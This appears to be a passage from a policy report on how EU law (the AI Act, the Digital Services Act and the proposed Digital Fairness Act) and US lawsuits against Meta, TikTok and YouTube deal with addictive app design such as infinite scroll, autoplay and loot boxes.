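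Present bias is hard to fit under the second condition. At midnight the nurse knows the time and when her shift starts, so her decision to keep watching is hard to call uninformed. Her lawyer could point out that the preamble also mentions autonomy and free choice, and that a warning about techniques people can't resist makes little sense if only missing information counts. The company's lawyer could answer that the binding text refers to an "informed decision" and doesn't mention willpower.

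The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. One night of short sleep is unlikely to be enough, but two hundred might be if someone could show that the system had caused them. The most likely cases involve people like the minority in Allcott and colleagues' experiment whose self-control problems increased their use the most.

The ban in paragraph 1(b) is easier to apply in one respect, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique or an uninformed decision. It applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One example in the guidelines is a game that analyses how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use.

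Present bias isn't on that list. Under the guidelines, "social or economic situation" includes temporary unemployment and heavy debt as well as extreme poverty. It excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can have those, and the same reasoning would exclude trouble resisting one more video. Long-lasting depression or gambling disorder might count as a disability. But an adult with a β of 0.5 and no diagnosis, job loss or debts can rely only on the first ban, with its awkward second condition.

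Most ordinary selling falls outside both bans. According to the preamble, advertising that complies with other laws isn't in itself harmful manipulation. Under the guidelines, personalised recommendations count as lawful persuasion if they are transparent and users can control them.

### What the largest platforms have to do

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulation more generally. Online platforms may not design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Nobody has to prove significant harm, and the word "free" makes it easier to argue that the ban covers interfaces that exploit weak self-control. However, the ban doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, including many sales techniques.

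The Commission has used Article 25 against deception. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned the blue ticks that X sold as a sign that an account was "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind it. A feed that doesn't mislead users about its contents but is hard to leave is a very different case.

For such feeds, the Commission relies on Articles 34 and 35, which apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The articles don't mention addictive design, but the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* cites Recital 83 of the Act's preamble, which lists interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions"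 as a source of such risks.

An early case, over the app TikTok Lite, ended quickly. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in 2024 and gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. Giving up a new rewards scheme didn't require TikTok to change its main product, whereas removing infinite scroll would.

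On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender in its main product. Verfassungsblog (2026), a German legal blog, describes this as a shift of attention from illegal content to platform design. The Commission considered that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in the behavioural data it held, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the tiny effect that the default limit for teenagers had in the company's own tests.

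The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. These changes resemble the page breaks and firm limits that an app has little commercial reason to adopt alone. TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it.

The Commission then issued preliminary findings against Meta on 10 July 2026. It had been investigating since May 2024 whether Facebook and Instagram might stimulate behavioural addictions in children and draw them into "rabbit holes", where a recommender leads someone to more and more of the same kind of material. On 6 November 2026 it issued preliminary findings about rabbit holes against TikTok too. Rabbit holes are a different problem from the nurse's. A person can go to bed on time every night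 and still see little but extreme diets, and page breaks wouldn't help them. The remedy would have to change what the recommender chooses, or give people a signal that keeps working even after they slip. In many of the feeds in Kaplan and colleagues' audit, such signals did not keep working.

Preliminary findings are accusations, and companies can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission may accept binding commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite, or impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company can challenge the decision in court, where the argument would probably be about what counts as a reasonable step. Articles 34 and 35 don't forbid infinite scroll, so a platform could keep it by showing that other measures reduced the risk enough.

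### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to companies of any size that sell to consumers, including those that are not platforms. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which member states implement through 27 sets of national rules, with a single regulation that applies directly. The European Commission explains in the memorandum introducing its proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that the directive predates the data and attention economy. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

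Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", a term that suggests buying something. Article 3(3) would clarify that continuing to use a service counts as one, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). This could matter a great deal for video apps, because the nurse's decision to watch another clip would then fall under consumer law even though she pays nothing.

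Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would cover any trader with a website or app. An annex lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) puts their number at ten, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that falsely claiming a product has almost sold out would also be illegal. The Commission could add to the annex without a new law. Article 29 would ban designs that undermine compliance with the new rules.

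Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which reward people for coming back every day. It would mostly just require companies to let people switch these features off. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the draft, also mentions notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and AI systems that simulate a human relationship to keep people engaged. Companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye might therefore need an off switch, and the guilt-inducing messages themselves might break Article 10.

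Several other articles protect children much more than adults. The table combines accounts from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog and Meineck's (2026) *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, an analysis for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. Loot boxes are paid packages in video games with random contents.

| Practice | If the customer is a minor | If the customer is an adult |
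| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts based on profiling (Article 12) | Banned if the company knows the customer's age with reasonable certainty | Banned only if they use sensitive data, such as data on health or beliefs |
| Personalised prices likely to cause harm (Article 13) | Banned if the company knows the customer's age with reasonable certainty | Banned if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable |
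| Paid-for virtual currencies (Article 14) | Off until a parent approves | Allowed, with prices in real money |
| Loot boxes (Article 15) | Banned | Allowed, with the odds disclosed and an option to switch them off |

Articles 12 and 13 are narrower than they look. Neither would oblige a company to process extra data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable, so a company that doesn't know would often not be in breach. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred an option that included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this ban out, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The ban would have come closer than anything else in the package to prohibiting the individual targeting that Calo feared in 2014.

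The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaches that affect consumers across much of the EU. When national authorities act together in cross-border cases, the maximum fine in each country would have to be at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

### A loot box at half past midnight

Suppose a 41-year-old man plays a free football game on his phone. The game sells €5 packs of random players. He has decided to spend no more than €20 a month, but the game's software has detected that he tends to buy after losing late at night. At half past midnight, just after a defeat, it sends him an offer. He spends €150 a month, or €1,800 a year.

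The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only if the player has a vulnerability, such as heavy debts or a disability, that the system exploits. For the ban on manipulation, investigators would first need to know whether the timing of the offer changed what people did. The company may have data that shows this. Suppose it sent the offer to 1,000 players at random times and 80 bought a pack, then sent it to another 1,000 at times its software picked and 120 did. About a third of the second group's purchases would then be due to the timing. But timing can raise sales without manipulating anyone, as when an umbrella seller sets up his stall in the rain. The regulator would still have to prove that the timing impaired the players' ability to make an informed decision, and that the losses were significant. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the software had used players'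 own spending limits to find the moment when they usually break them.

The Digital Services Act would probably not cover the game, because a game counts as an online platform only if it spreads its users' content to the public. If the offer reached the man as an advert on Instagram, Meta might have to consider such adverts in its risk assessment. Article 25 would still be little help, because consumer law governs sales to consumers. A national authority could try to use the 2005 directive, which already bans aggressive sales practices, but it would have to show that this particular practice was unfair.

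Under the Digital Fairness Act, the game would have to tell him the odds of getting each kind of player and let him switch the packs off. He might also be able to turn off the midnight notifications, though the company could argue that an offer sent after he loses is related to his activity. A sophisticated player would use these switches, but a naive one may not, because he expects to stick to €20 without them.

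Article 12 wouldn't stop the company from using his playing record to choose the moment. It would if the company had labelled him a problem gambler, because that is information about his health. But a model can learn to favour people who spend after midnight without using such a label, and it may pick out much the same people. The Court of Justice has held that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a regulator could argue that this model uses health data too. The regulator wouldn't need that argument if the Commission had included the wider ban.

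The remaining provision is Article 10, under which a court could find that an offer timed for a moment of weak self-control is likely to manipulate the person who receives it. The proposal would also let authorities judge a practice that targets vulnerable people by its effect on them, and Article 5(3) extends vulnerability to any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A gambling disorder may well qualify, but being tired and annoyed after losing a football match probably doesn't.

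### An off switch nobody uses

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended.

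She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off unless people chose them. That figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants, because it covers only participants who already wanted action. Meta's experience with hidden like counts is better evidence that defaults matter, but it also partly supports the Commission, because most people switched the default off. The Commission could instead require companies to make every user choose.

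Meineck fears that the new switches could become as tiresome as cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to make them confusing and then blame the law for the annoyance. She also worries that a company might use an off switch to defend a feature that would otherwise break the ban on manipulative design. The text doesn't make clear how the two rules interact.

Academics have welcomed parts of the proposal and want other parts to go further. Sibony and colleagues approve of treating vulnerability as something that can result from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the draft requires too much, since exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. Sibony and colleagues would also let the Commission update the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. In a brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), written before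 the proposal came out, Albert, Sax and Helberger argued that the law should blacklist certain addictive designs as well as deceptive ones. The proposal blacklists the deceptive designs and provides a switch for the addictive ones.

Meineck's main complaint is that the draft recognises vulnerable adults in its rules on prices but lets companies sell them loot boxes. He also wants a complete ban on tracking and profiling for advertising, with adverts chosen to suit their context instead, such as adverts for sports equipment in a fitness app. The ban would stop the football game from using one man's record of defeats to time its adverts to him, but the game could still advertise to every player at half past midnight, when many people are easier to tempt.

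### Enforcement or a new law?

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, called addictive design a "made-up category". It argued that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission had no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a rule against "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television.

ITIF is right about the diagnosis, and evidence about individual features such as autoplay is limited. But neither a rule about compulsive or excessive use nor the evidence from time limits depends on anyone having a disorder. The objection about books is harder to answer, because "excessive" needs a standard. The law could borrow Allcott and colleagues' test of whether people would reject a feature when choosing in advance, and most novels would pass that test.

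Companies also argue that Europe already has enough law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025), a trade association's response to the Commission's plans, said that existing rules cover manipulative design, addictive features and subscription traps, and asked for "enforcement, not a new law". After the proposal came out, three associations of retailers and online sellers called for effective enforcement and for new rules only where there are real gaps, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

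Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says the practices spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through a complex assessment of each case. They don't have to do this for practices on a blacklist. 张 reports that the Commission expects companies to spend €678 million a year on complying. It estimates the benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion a year, about twenty times as much, but this includes the value of lost time. That part of the estimate depends on how much of their screen time people would rather have back, which even careful experiments measure only roughly.

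The Commission also wants a new law because it plans to investigate the largest cross-border cases itself instead of leaving them to national authorities, and it can legally do so only under rules that apply directly in every member state. Turning the 2005 directive into a regulation would therefore provide some of the enforcement that DIGITALEUROPE asked for, even if Parliament and the Council removed every new rule on addictive design.

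## What have American courts decided about addictive design?

American juries and judges have applied existing laws on negligence, deception and public nuisance to addictive design, while European officials have drafted new rules. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube partly responsible for harming a young woman's mental health. New Mexico won $942 million in penalties and payments from Meta, which also agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps in most other states. None of these outcomes bans infinite scroll or autoplay, and the new limits protect only people under 18.

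### Suing over the feed instead of the posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a stranger posts a dangerous diet on Instagram, a reader who tries it normally can't hold Meta liable for the post. Congress feared that services would otherwise restrict speech or stop moderating it. To get around this protection, plaintiffs sued over features the companies built themselves.

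The highest court in Massachusetts accepted this approach in Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The judges held that Section 230 covers harm from users' posts, whereas the state was complaining about Meta's own conduct. It objected to four kinds of feature on Instagram:

- about forty types of notification, all on by default
- infinite scroll and autoplay
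- posts that vanish after a day, which play on teenagers' fear of missing out
- rewards that arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine

The state also alleged that Meta delays new posts when a user refreshes the feed, to build anticipation. The court had to assume that all this was true, because it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. Massachusetts later joined the settlement with Meta, so a trial will probably never test these claims.

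After it lost in Los Angeles, Meta's main objection was that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Meta has a point, since people wouldn't keep scrolling without content that interested them. But a company can show the same videos with or without autoplay. If teenagers watched for 90 minutes with autoplay and 80 without it, the feature would account for the extra ten minutes.

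Recommenders are harder to separate from content, because they choose among other people's posts. A federal appeals court has held that TikTok's recommendations are the company's own speech and so fall outside Section 230, as Mass Law Blog explains. That reasoning could still help companies, because the First Amendment protects speech from government interference. In August 2026, however, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

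The law is unsettled. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that criticizes the Massachusetts ruling, notes that a federal decision in the social media addiction cases contains language that supports Meta. Section 230 may also protect chatbot makers less, because it covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot writes its own replies.

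### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was a 20-year-old woman. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health struggles. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, but both settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

Her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay could make people use the platforms longer and less intentionally. YouTube argued in part that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

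On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks (Scientific American, 2026). It found that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Jurors did not find Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

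In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta gave notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, leaving their detailed arguments for later. An appeal court could reverse the verdict on Section 230 alone, without deciding whether the apps harmed the plaintiff. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the case could influence thousands of similar suits; a thousand verdicts of the same size would cost the companies $6 billion.

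### What Meta knew about teenagers

*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, contains much of the evidence about what Meta knew. It comes from a separate case that the state's attorney general brought over both mental health and the sexual exploitation of children.

In an internal presentation from May 2020, Meta's researchers wrote that the teenage brain is "usually about 80% mature", and that the unfinished part handles judgement, planning and foresight. They called teenagers "very vulnerable" because they lack a mature frontal cortex to limit their indulgence in emotion, novelty and reward. The presentation also linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.

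By August 2022, Meta's own figures showed that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week had signs of problematic use. For 7.4 per cent, the signs included late-night use that was probably cutting into their sleep. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". Yet in June 2023 Meta's researchers wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

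Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta's data let it predict "moment to moment" what a user is most likely to engage with. He said Meta could instead ask people more often what they value and judge its changes over longer periods. The judge concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers.

These documents are good evidence that Meta went on maximising engagement even though it knew many of its users had weak self-control. But they describe teenagers as a group, and don't show that Meta estimated any one teenager's self-control or chose the moment when it was weakest. A system that predicts engagement might do this without anyone at the company knowing, but the evidence in the judgment doesn't establish that either.

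### A penalty for deception and a limit on hours

The New Mexico case had two phases. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer law by misleading people about risks. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many under-18s in the state had used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them, or would have stayed away if it had. They estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The penalty was therefore for Meta's statements and omissions rather than for infinite scroll.

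In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the harm to children as the pollution.

On 6 August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, display warnings and restrict its AI chatbots (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The safeguards apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and many depend on Meta being able to tell who is under 18. Meta said it would appeal.

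The monthly limit averages three hours a day. The most active 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, so they would have to cut their use by more than a third. But a teenager could still scroll for six hours every other night without exceeding the limit, so it does little to prevent long sessions.

### The settlement with most of the states

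A third case reached trial on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children. Meta settled eight days later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) reports that the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) puts the number of states at 48, probably because it includes Texas, which made a separate agreement. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement.

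Meta will pay up to about $17.2 billion over ten years, of which about $12.2 billion is guaranteed. It denies the allegations and admits no wrongdoing. PPC Land describes the terms in detail:

| Feature | What changes for users under 18 |
| --- | --- |
| Daily use | Two hours in total across Instagram and Facebook, unless a parent allows more |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent allows it |
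| Push notifications | Muted from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Pauses | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Like counts | Hidden, unless a parent allows them |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can switch it off, and parents can keep it off |
| Personalised feed | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow |

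The time limits are much firmer than TikTok's default limit for teenagers, which they could extend themselves. Here a teenager needs a parent's permission to continue. But messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, so someone who has used up the allowance can still watch long videos until midnight.

The settlement does less about the feed itself. A Stanford researcher points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that it doesn't change infinite scroll. The personalised feed also remains the default, and few people change defaults. But Meta must ask teenagers every 90 days which feed they want, with no answer preselected, so they won't have to find the setting themselves. Other critics object that the terms rely too heavily on parents, and some teenagers have parents who won't supervise them.

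The agreement also includes terms meant to address competition between apps. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by similar rules, Meta's limit will fall to one hour per app and its night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta must pay the remaining $5 billion only if those companies also become bound to make comparable payments, which gives the states a financial reason to pursue them. Meta (2026) has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, perhaps because it would otherwise lose teenagers' time to them.

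It is too early to know whether any of this works. The pauses and the chronological feed are due by late December 2026, and the time limits by late February 2027. An independent auditor will receive data on how well the pauses work for heavy users, which could be some of the best evidence yet on this kind of safeguard. But the auditor only has to publish a summary, so outside researchers may never see the figures.

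Meta's settlement with the states doesn't end the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

### What the cases show about cause

In court, something can count as a cause of harm without being the main cause. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, it can contribute in combination with other causes, as long as it is a "significant link". The "substantial factor" test used by the Los Angeles jury is similar. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. These standards are reasonable because courts must decide disputes on the evidence available. But nobody can observe how K.G.M.'s childhood would have gone without autoplay, and one verdict doesn't show how often such features harm other people.

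The New Mexico judge did hear estimates for a whole population. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, calculated that 1 in 10 of its children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. His analysis used a 2023 survey of students and published research.

A simplified example shows what such estimates assume. In the survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If 200 in 1,000 lighter users had symptoms, 272 in 1,000 heavy users would. Attributing the extra 72 to social media assumes that the two groups would otherwise have been equally depressed. Ward adjusted for other differences the survey recorded, but depressed teenagers may also turn to social media more, and a single survey can't easily separate the two effects.

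Three of Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what doctors and teachers had seen. That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't settle the scientific question. In the largest trials, adults who left Facebook or Instagram felt only slightly better, though that result may not apply to teenagers.

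Ward's figures also cover social media as a whole, including bullying and upsetting posts, so they don't show how much harm came from infinite scroll or the recommender. The settlement provides even less evidence of cause, because it ended the trial before the jury could decide.

Adults would find it harder to win on the same grounds. The New Mexico judgment relies heavily on the fact that teenagers' brains are still developing, and K.G.M.'s claims were about her childhood. American law does protect adults from some practices, as Amazon's settlement over Prime showed, but that case wasn't about compulsive use. The remedies would also be hard to apply to adults, because the settlement lets parents decide when to relax a child's limit. For the nurse, someone would first have to decide whether she or a court should set the limit.
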